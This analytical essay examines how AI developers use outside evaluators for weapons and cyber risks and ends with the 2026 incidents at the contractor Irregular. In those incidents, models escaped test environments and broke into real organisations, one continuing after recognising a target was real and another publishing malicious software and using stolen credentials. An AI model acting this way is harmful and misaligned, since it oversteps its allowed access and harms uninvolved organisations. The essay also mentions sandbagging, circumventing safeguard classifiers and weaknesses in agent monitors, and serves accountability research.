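Short tests can err in either direction, since a hurried evaluator may not have time to repeat a surprising result. On balance they probably favour the developer, because it takes time to find the prompts and tools that bring out everything a model can do, and an evaluator who runs out of time may conclude that the model lacks a capability it has. SecureBio states in its public reports when access was insufficient, which at least lets readers discount the result.

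For weapons tests, the most important kind of access is to a model without refusals, which developers can provide at the black-box level. OpenAI gave biosecurity and cyber testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI's record on access is therefore better than is typical, though its published terms don't guarantee a minimum time.

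Even a well-equipped evaluator has to trust the developer on some points, such as whether the model it tested is the one the public will get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, and they put the best current practice at the lowest level.

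An investigation at OpenAI shows that the findings of an outside review can depend on the evaluator's persistence. After agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A team with less time or skill might have based its findings on the incomplete set.

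### Choice of method

Of OpenAI's three forms of outside testing, only independent evaluation meets the condition on method. OpenAI gives a fair reason for running the experiments itself in methodology reviews. Testing how far an attacker could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss took large-scale computing that few outsiders have. But such a review deserves less weight than a test the reviewers designed.

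SecureBio, which chooses its own methods, can also check whether a developer has tuned a model to its questions. It keeps one set of tasks private and regularly compares the model's scores on that set with its scores on the others. A model that did much worse on the private set would probably have been tuned to the others. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any of its tests, but the comparison doesn't depend on their obeying that rule.

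The right to choose a method doesn't help a tester much if the tester can't pay for it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer told him that its model could simply find new flaws on the open internet.

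### Freedom to publish

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and must submit any publication to OpenAI for review and written approval. The contract treats everything an unreleased model produces, and any work the assessor creates with it, as OpenAI's confidential information. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

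These restrictions have limits. Under one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model. The permission to publish helps little with weapons tests, because the most informative results come from helpful-only models, which aren't released to the public.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, and SecureBio published its finding that GPT-5.5's help for expert actors was a critical concern. At least one unwelcome conclusion about weapons has therefore reached the public. Outsiders can't tell how many others remain unpublished, and the company's power to withhold approval can influence a report even if the company never uses it.

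SecureBio gives developers much narrower rights. It shows them its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it doesn't let them conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It also states whether redactions, including those it makes to withhold hazardous content, materially affect its conclusions. Where possible, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to keep the company from quoting its findings out of context.

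An evaluator probably could not keep to these principles under a contract like OpenAI's, because a right to approve a whole report is broader than a right to remove trade secrets from it. In a dispute, the contract would presumably prevail over principles the evaluator has published on its website.

### Pay and goodwill

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. SecureBio charges only some companies and discloses in its public reports whether it was paid. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this kind of work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free model use. METR has other funding, and its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

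These arrangements meet the condition on pay, but a tester on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client who may hire it again. A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, found that this effect can be large. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

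No AI developer assigns its evaluators at random. Brundage and colleagues recommend measures milder than random assignment, including standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

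Access may be a stronger incentive than money. "You have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, because companies share their unreleased models voluntarily. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face hack, but said they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. That worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest, a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, would have made no difference because METR doesn't take developers' money.

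### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the first step in his plan was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

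In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. If its contracts now match that description, this would be a real change from the approval clause it had published a year earlier.

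Anthropic carried out part of its pledge on 15 October. It announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged documents, and they generally can't see the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR has separated the team from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

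Other evaluators have weaker rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers the company is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None |
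| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, and METR has reviewed the chapters on misalignment and automated research. SecureBio has the least freedom to publish, so a favourable review from it will be less informative than one from METR. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights for new evaluators while they learn how its models work, and it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. But SecureBio already has experience with Anthropic's models. It helped Anthropic build virology tests for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and has published a pilot review of the previous risk report.

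In September, Anthropic also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's access and reporting rights were still under negotiation then, and Anthropic said in October that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage.

OpenAI had announced no comparable embedded team by late November. The closest public example is a three-week exercise, published on 22 October. One METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, before either company made a pledge. Short visits like these can produce useful findings, but an embedded team can notice things that the company didn't think to show a visitor.

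Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the supervision. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell still considers the access a real step forward.

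### Whether developers want the scrutiny or the name

Critics suspect that developers value the outside name more than the scrutiny. A company that breaks all four conditions can still benefit from naming a respected tester, because few readers will see the contract. Developers also choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that readers can rarely tell from public accounts whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

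An outsider's warning also doesn't usually oblige a company to do anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision. A developer with such a policy can name its testers, publish their concerns and release the model without breaking any commitment.

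Developers reply first that they have secrets to protect. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Outsiders also have security problems. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

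This justifies redacting secrets but not vetoing a whole report. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a developer can protect its secrets with narrow redactions alone. The harder cases involve secrets that matter to the risk, as the details of how a company trained a model may well do. In those cases, the best available compromise is probably to let the evaluator say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. Some other protections that companies have discussed would be more harmful. Reuters reports that one was to have a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This would undermine the private staff interviews that METR wants, since few people criticise their employer in front of a colleague.

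OpenAI's concern for factual accuracy is reasonable too, because a wrong claim about a model's weapons capabilities could do harm. But a developer can get mistakes corrected without controlling the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to point out factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. If the evaluator refuses to correct a mistake, the company can publish its own reply.

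Developers have more evidence for their claim that outsiders find blind spots. During the gpt-oss review, outside recommendations led OpenAI to change how it retrained the model to simulate an attacker. OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and explained why it rejected others. Outsiders also found new weaknesses in its monitoring system, which a company interested only in a respectable name wouldn't have wanted them to look for. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original criticism and an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

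These cases show that developers do use outside scrutiny, so the critics' general charge goes too far. Even so, the cases don't show that a favourable report on weapons deserves much trust. A company can learn a great deal from a confidential review, but the public learns nothing from it unless the reviewer could have published unfavourable findings. The critics are therefore more convincing about what outside names add for readers than about why developers hire outsiders.

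### Legal duties to use outside assessors

Some developers may use outsiders because a law or code requires it. The most specific rules are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. According to Stelling and colleagues, signing is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers of models with systemic risk.

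A signatory has to assess a model's risks before putting it on the EU market, including those from CBRN weapons and offensive cyber. As well as running its own tests, it must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions:

1. The model is similarly safe or safer, for that risk, than a suitable reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable.
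2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code therefore calls for outside testing mainly when a model brings new risk, which is also when an independent opinion is most useful. The second exception matters most in fields where specialists are scarce. Developers must also give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't specify what this means. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which they interpret as roughly black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

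American rules are looser for now. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. The disclosure rule still creates some pressure, because a developer that used none has to say so. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits from 2028. These audits won't necessarily include weapons tests, because an auditor may be able to do the job by checking a company's records against its published commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also includes independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how evaluators should work.

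Compliance can't explain how the practice began, because OpenAI has supported independent tests of its unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023, two years before the EU published its Code. The law more likely explains why developers will continue, and why they may extend outside testing to risks they once assessed alone. A company that expects a legal duty also has a reason to develop its own arrangements early, since regulators may copy them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed the Californian and Illinois bills, and that Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for four kinds of risk, including cyber and biological weapons. He also wants a government agency that can block dangerous models. Such an agency could stop Anthropic's own releases, which is some evidence that the company doesn't only want to look responsible.

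### Shifting blame

Observers might also suspect that developers hire outsiders to share the blame if a model helps an attacker. If a developer were sued, evidence that it had consulted recognised experts could help to prove that it took reasonable care. No developer has given this reason or would be likely to.

There is little public evidence that an outside name shifts responsibility away from the developer. OpenAI's published contract extracts cover publication and confidentiality but not liability, which other parts of the contracts may address. Developers also present the decision to release a model as their own, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

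An outside report can also expose a developer to more blame. If someone had used GPT-5.5 to plan an attack, SecureBio's published concern about expert actors would have shown that OpenAI had received a warning. A company that mainly wanted protection from blame would avoid evaluators who publish their own conclusions and prefer confidential contractors who answer narrow questions. Developers do use many such contractors, but scarcity and cost explain that just as well. Cases where testing goes wrong, as it did at a shared contractor in 2026, would be better evidence of developers' motives, because the developer then has to say whose fault it was.

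## Whether outsourcing weakens a developer's understanding of its models

An outside specialist can make a safety claim more believable and still leave the developer unable to explain the evidence behind it. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Interpreting a test result takes expertise in the subject of the test, such as virology or hacking.
2. People gain that expertise largely by doing the work.
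3. Outsourcing moves the work, and the expertise it builds, to another organisation.
4. A developer that outsources its tests therefore understands its own models less well than one that does the tests itself.

The conclusion that outsourcing weakens a developer's understanding of its models depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. A company that hires a consultancy to grade biological plans loses practice only if its own staff would have graded them. If it has no biologists, it might have skipped the test or done it badly, and it learns something even from a score with no explanation. The argument also assumes that the outside firm passes on little of what it learns, which is true of only some arrangements.

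### Absorptive capacity

Management research gives some support to the second premise. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Similarly, firms that do their own research make better use of outside research.

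Learning a subject takes sustained effort, according to Cohen and Levinthal, so a developer whose staff only attend a consultancy's final presentation probably learns little about biology. Hiring one virologist to explain outside knowledge to everyone else is also of little use if the people who set thresholds and design safeguards lack the background to understand the advice.

Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that a firm can gain this capacity just by hiring staff or consultants when the new knowledge must be combined with the firm's other activities. Using that knowledge depends largely on things specific to the firm, which people learn only by working there. A visiting virologist who knows what makes a laboratory protocol fail still doesn't know how the developer trains, prompts and filters its model.

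The most worrying part of the theory is what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. It no longer recognises the signs that the field has become important, and returning becomes more expensive. A developer that left all of its biology work to outsiders might not notice that it had begun asking them the wrong questions.

This research is a limited guide to weapons testing, because Cohen and Levinthal studied commercial innovation and tested their theory on firms' research spending, not on how well anyone understood a product's dangers. The theory also implies that some outsourcing is harmless. A firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is complex and not aimed at the firm's needs, and it makes no difference in the extreme case where anybody could use the knowledge without special expertise. A developer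 needs little expertise to use a report that a model stayed below a threshold, but it needs more to use an explanation of why a virology protocol the model wrote would fail.

### The intelligent-customer rule

Companies that run nuclear sites also rely on contractors for specialised safety work, so their regulators have had to decide how much a company must understand for itself. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, expects the holder of a nuclear site licence to be an "intelligent customer" for work that could affect nuclear safety. The licensee must be able to:

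- understand where and when it needs work done;
- specify the work and set suitable standards for it;
- supervise and control the work;
- review the result and decide whether to accept it.

To do this, the licensee keeps a "core safety capability" within its own organisation, meaning enough technical, operational and managerial people to understand the safety case (the documented argument that the site is safe) and to stay in control of safety at all times. In separate guidance on supervising operations, ONR also expects the licensee to have enough qualified staff of its own to manage contractors on the site. These people can include contractors who work inside the organisation, go through its training and follow its procedures, although ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement.

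The rule is less demanding than the first premise of the worry might suggest, because a licensee doesn't need to know enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself. If contractors prepare a safety case, the licensee must be able to tell whether they used an appropriate method and the right data. It must also understand the limits of their analysis, challenge it where necessary, and lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. By this standard, a developer could let virologists write the virology questions as long as its own staff could say what the questions cover, what they leave out and what a high score would mean.

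ONR also expects a licensee that depends on a scarce specialist contractor to assess that weakness, justify it and explain what it would do if the contract ended. Under the same approach, AI developers that share a few biosecurity suppliers would have to do this too. ONR accepts that a company building its first power station may start out relying on the reactor's designer for much of the design knowledge, but it expects the company to plan how to acquire that knowledge as the project advances. Similarly, a developer new to biology could reasonably start out dependent on outsiders, but it would have to build its own expertise over time.

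ONR is cautious partly because, by its account, decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because a reactor's designers can explain what each part is for, while nobody designed a language model's knowledge of virology. Even a developer with excellent biologists may therefore not know in advance what to ask its contractors to test. This makes it harder to be an intelligent customer for AI testing, and gives developers more reason to have their own staff take part in open-ended testing.

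### What a developer learns from three arrangements

Understanding a model involves knowing at least what it scored, why it got that score, how to reduce the risk, and whether to release it. A developer can often answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others.

A developer that receives a benchmark score from an outside body mainly learns how well its model did on that test. OpenAI learned from SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 that the model had outscored every human expert on knowledge questions, and how it compared with other leading models. SecureBio described the model's results on longer tasks, in which it acts as an agent, as strong but "less conclusive".

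When SecureBio gives a developer only a summary score for its private tasks, the developer can't tell why the model failed. A model may get a virology question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, misreads the image or refuses to answer, and these causes call for different responses. A lack of knowledge is reassuring for now, for example, but a refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could extract with a jailbreak.

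The developer may not be able to consult the transcripts either. For its outside evaluations of GPT-5, OpenAI offered "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it would not store the testers' questions or the model's answers. This protects the evaluator's tests but stops OpenAI's staff from studying the results.

A high score can overstate a model's ability, too. SecureBio's reviewers doubted that GPT-6 Astra's full-credit answer on evading DNA screening would work well in practice. OpenAI knew of their doubts only because it received their comments as well as the scores.

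Anthropic's nuclear classifier has almost the opposite strengths. The company can run and adjust the filter to reduce the risk, but secrecy keeps it from learning exactly why an answer worried the government's testers. If a new model could help with nuclear weapons in a way the government's list doesn't cover, Anthropic would probably depend on the NNSA to notice.

Developers learn the most when their own staff work with the specialists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government testers attacked the classifiers that protect its models from misuse. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were weak, and access to the classifiers' scores during testing. The two sides were in contact daily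 during critical phases. When the testers found a general way past the safeguards, Anthropic redesigned them to remove the underlying weakness instead of just blocking that attack, which would have been very difficult if the testers had sent only a failure rate.

Anthropic wrote this account partly to encourage similar partnerships, so it had little reason to dwell on failures. The work also concerned machine learning, in which Anthropic's engineers were already experts. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts that people learn quickly from outsiders about subjects they already know well. The same engineers might not learn as much virology from a virologist.

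| Arrangement | What the model scored | Why | How to reduce the risk | Whether to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score from an outside body | Clear, with comparisons to people and other models | Mostly unknown without comments or transcripts | Shows which subjects need attention | Useful if the developer has chosen a threshold beforehand |
| Nuclear classifier built from a government list | High-level metrics only | Unknown | A working filter for the dangers on the list | The developer has to trust the agency's guidance |
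| Joint work by experts and developer staff | Clear | Known as far as the staff can follow the experts | The staff can redesign safeguards themselves | The developer has evidence that it can explain and defend |

### How outside work can build skill

Working with outsiders can increase a developer's expertise. The best examples come from hacking, because Anthropic's in-house Frontier Red Team does much of this work. Throughout 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed mainly for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter but did worse than the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

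The red team's project with Carnegie Mellon University helped explain why Anthropic's models could not successfully attack the university's simulated networks on their own. With the project's software tools, Claude carried out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. The tools did some of the planning, which suggests that planning was a large part of what the models lacked. Anthropic expected later models to need such tools less. If it had bought the network exercise from a contractor and received only a score of zero, it would have had much less basis for that forecast.

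Expertise also went from the developer to the government. Anthropic told the NNSA how it identified and reduced risks in other weapons fields, and the agency adapted those methods to nuclear weapons. A developer that had outsourced all of its work on weapons risks would have had little expertise of this kind to share.

In biology, the Frontier Red Team relied more on outside experts, who disagreed. Some who tested Claude in early 2025 saw improvements in its knowledge of certain aspects of weapons, while others stressed that its plans had too many critical failures to succeed. Anthropic had to weigh these opinions itself, and it concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. A company with no biological expertise would have been tempted to choose the more convenient opinion.

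Anthropic also warned in March 2025 that its models were getting closer to needing ASL-3 safeguards, and two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with them. The forecast was right, though Anthropic was partly predicting its own decision to apply the safeguards.

This evidence comes from the company's own article, which also advertises jobs on the team. Still, the article describes specific work that the company could not have done if it had only bought test scores. This supports the view that outside partners can build a developer's skills, at least when the developer has capable staff to work with them.

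### OpenAI's gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology or hacking. Few outsiders could run the experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to check the method.

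OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model in two stages. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version to browse the web and use biological data from human experts, and another to solve hacking challenges. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the High level.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper and unpublished details of its training data, and they could question its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. According to METR (2025), OpenAI had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess whether releasing the model was a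 good idea.

OpenAI gained some lasting knowledge from the review. The reviewers focused much of their attention on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory protocols. It mattered because it was the only one of the four biology tests METR considered on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for further checks, and reports that an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance and that OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models. OpenAI also created the test of laboratory mistakes that it was still using on GPT-6 Astra a year later.

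OpenAI also rejected some of the advice, including a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a signal its other tests did not. Whether or not that decision was right, ONR's definition of an intelligent customer includes being able to question outside advice and give reasons.

OpenAI could also extend an outside result. SecureBio found that a retrained gpt-oss generally did better on biology tasks than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1, but worse than o3. After two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Without staff who could run these tests, it would have had to rely on SecureBio's comparison, which was already out of date. The new comparison also made the release easier to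 defend, so ideally an outsider would have checked it.

In this review, the outside evaluator, METR, depended on OpenAI. METR could judge how well OpenAI had done the experiments, but not whether the results fell below the High level, because OpenAI did not disclose its criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR counted its request for clear criteria as only partly met, which may be why its table lists 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while it says OpenAI counted 9.

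Outsiders depend on developers in ordinary capability tests too. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it kept control of its methods but received suggestions from OpenAI on how to bring out the model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues write, more generally, that today's auditors rely heavily on information from the company they audit.

These cases show that the first premise of the original worry is incomplete, because it mentions only expertise in the subject of the test. Interpreting a result also takes knowledge of how the developer trained the model, what it was trained on and how hard the testers tried to get the best out of it. Outsourcing leaves most of that knowledge with the developer. The greater danger may be that knowledge of the weapon and knowledge of the model are split between the specialist and the developer, and nobody has enough of both to interpret the result.

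### Evidence of lost understanding

There is no direct evidence that outsourcing has made a developer worse at understanding its models. Anthropic's accounts of its Frontier Red Team describe projects but not the number of specialists. OpenAI's gpt-oss card mentions that "our in-house cybersecurity expert" rated the difficulty of hacking challenges, but not how many colleagues that person had. Neither company describes how its teams changed as it used more outside testing, and neither account includes employees saying they struggled to interpret an outsider's result. The only evidence is indirect and comes from how the companies handled particular tests.

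OpenAI's use of the Virology Capabilities Test gives the worry some support. Its o3 report used an early format that hid the model's improvement over o1. During the gpt-oss review, after outsiders had made recommendations, OpenAI updated a virology evaluation that it called out of date. The main text of the gpt-oss card still described a 350-question set with an average human score of 40%, although OpenAI said in an appendix that it had also run the final 322-question set. Experts averaged 22.1% on the final set, so a reader who compared a score from one version with the human average from the other would badly misjudge the model.

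OpenAI, which had strong hacking expertise of its own, found that a public hacking benchmark's grader was unreliable and built a better one. In biology, by contrast, it improved its tests after outsiders had asked for changes. This fits the idea that in-house expertise helps a developer notice faults, but two examples can't establish it, and METR doesn't say who first noticed the problems with ProtocolQA.

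Other examples weaken the case for blaming outsourcing. The unreachable fivefold threshold in Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial was a flaw in work that the company had kept in-house. METR later found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, a subject on which the company has many experts. Developers can misjudge evidence in their own fields, so when they misjudge an outside test, outsourcing isn't necessarily the cause.

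Outsourcing may have weakened developers' understanding of their models, but this is unproven. The concern is more plausible for biology than for hacking, because developers do less of the biological work themselves and have fewer chances to learn from it.

### Which steps a developer can outsource

A developer loses almost no understanding of its model by having someone else run a fixed set of questions. It can also outsource most of the grading if it receives the marked answers and the graders' comments and has someone who can check a sample. A score alone is enough only for a narrow purpose, such as deciding whether to begin a more thorough test.

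Outsiders can also write the tasks and the marking scheme without much loss of understanding, provided they explain their choices to someone at the company who can follow the explanation. For nuclear weapons, secrecy law limits how much they can explain. Outsiders can help describe the threat too, but the developer needs to understand the description well enough to say in advance which results would change its plans.

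A developer loses understanding of its models if it outsources the interpretation of results. SecureBio can offer a valuable second opinion by publishing its own conclusion about a model's biological risks, but someone at the developer still has to be able to challenge that conclusion and connect it with what the company knows about the model. ONR's standard seems about right. The developer needs a few permanent biologists who work closely with its engineers and take part in some of the outside testing, but it doesn't need an expert in every family of viruses.

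Reducing the risk also falls largely to the developer, because only the developer can retrain the model or redesign the system around it. Outsiders can help by finding ways past a safeguard or listing warning signs.

The decision to release a model also has to stay with the developer. In nuclear safety, a licensee cannot pass its responsibility to a contractor, however much of the work the contractor does. If an AI developer can't judge the advice it receives, its advisers are in practice making the decision, even if the developer formally approves it.

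## The 2026 test accidents at a shared contractor

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations during one contractor's hacking tests, which should have been offline but had a live internet connection. All four developers failed to notice the connection, although developers employ skilled hackers themselves and so should be better at supervising outside hackers than outside virologists.

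The contractor was Irregular, the security firm that had built hacking challenges with Anthropic and assessed models for OpenAI. It was founded in 2023 and has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian article relaying CNBC's reporting. Irregular builds simulated company networks for models to attack. The firm says in its 14 August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release.

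### How the breaches came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from one of its own test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The earliest dated from April.

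All three happened in or around Irregular's test environment:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
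- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

On 27 July, Anthropic informed Irregular and contacted the three organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

The other developers' disclosures came out over the next seven weeks. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, which also shared its name with a fictional target. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the breach after a press report on 6 August, but a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's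 disclosure to 5 August. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed that Gemini had accessed the protected systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, it came across a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found nothing else as serious.

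| Developer | Known breaches | When they happened | How the developer found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents in seven runs | One in January, the others from April onwards | Its own search of its records | 30 July; the fourth in September |
| OpenAI | One website | Not given in OpenAI's post | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside organisation | Not given in Meta's statement | Irregular told it | 5 or 6 August |
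| Google | Three companies | May | Accounts differ | 18 September |

### Whose job it was to check

Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration" that neither knew about. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular left the internet connection open on purpose, thinking Anthropic had agreed to it, whereas a misconfiguration means that it was open by accident.

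Neither Irregular nor Anthropic says whose job it was to confirm that the tests were offline. Irregular says that the internet access was unintentional, but also that realistic tests sometimes need it, and it promises to agree each test's setup with customers more clearly. Anthropic says that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the runs live and read the records more thoroughly.

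Anthropic evidently had access to the records, since it found three incidents within two days of starting to look. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company monitored only some high-risk tests and generally ran automated reviews on just a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a reviewer reads a random fraction f of the runs and recognises every break-in, the chance of finding at least one of six bad runs is

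1 − (1 − f)^6

This gives about 6% for a reviewer who reads 1% of the runs, and 47% for one who reads 10%. Recognising a break-in is also difficult. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its records are full of simulated attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools raise constant false alarms.

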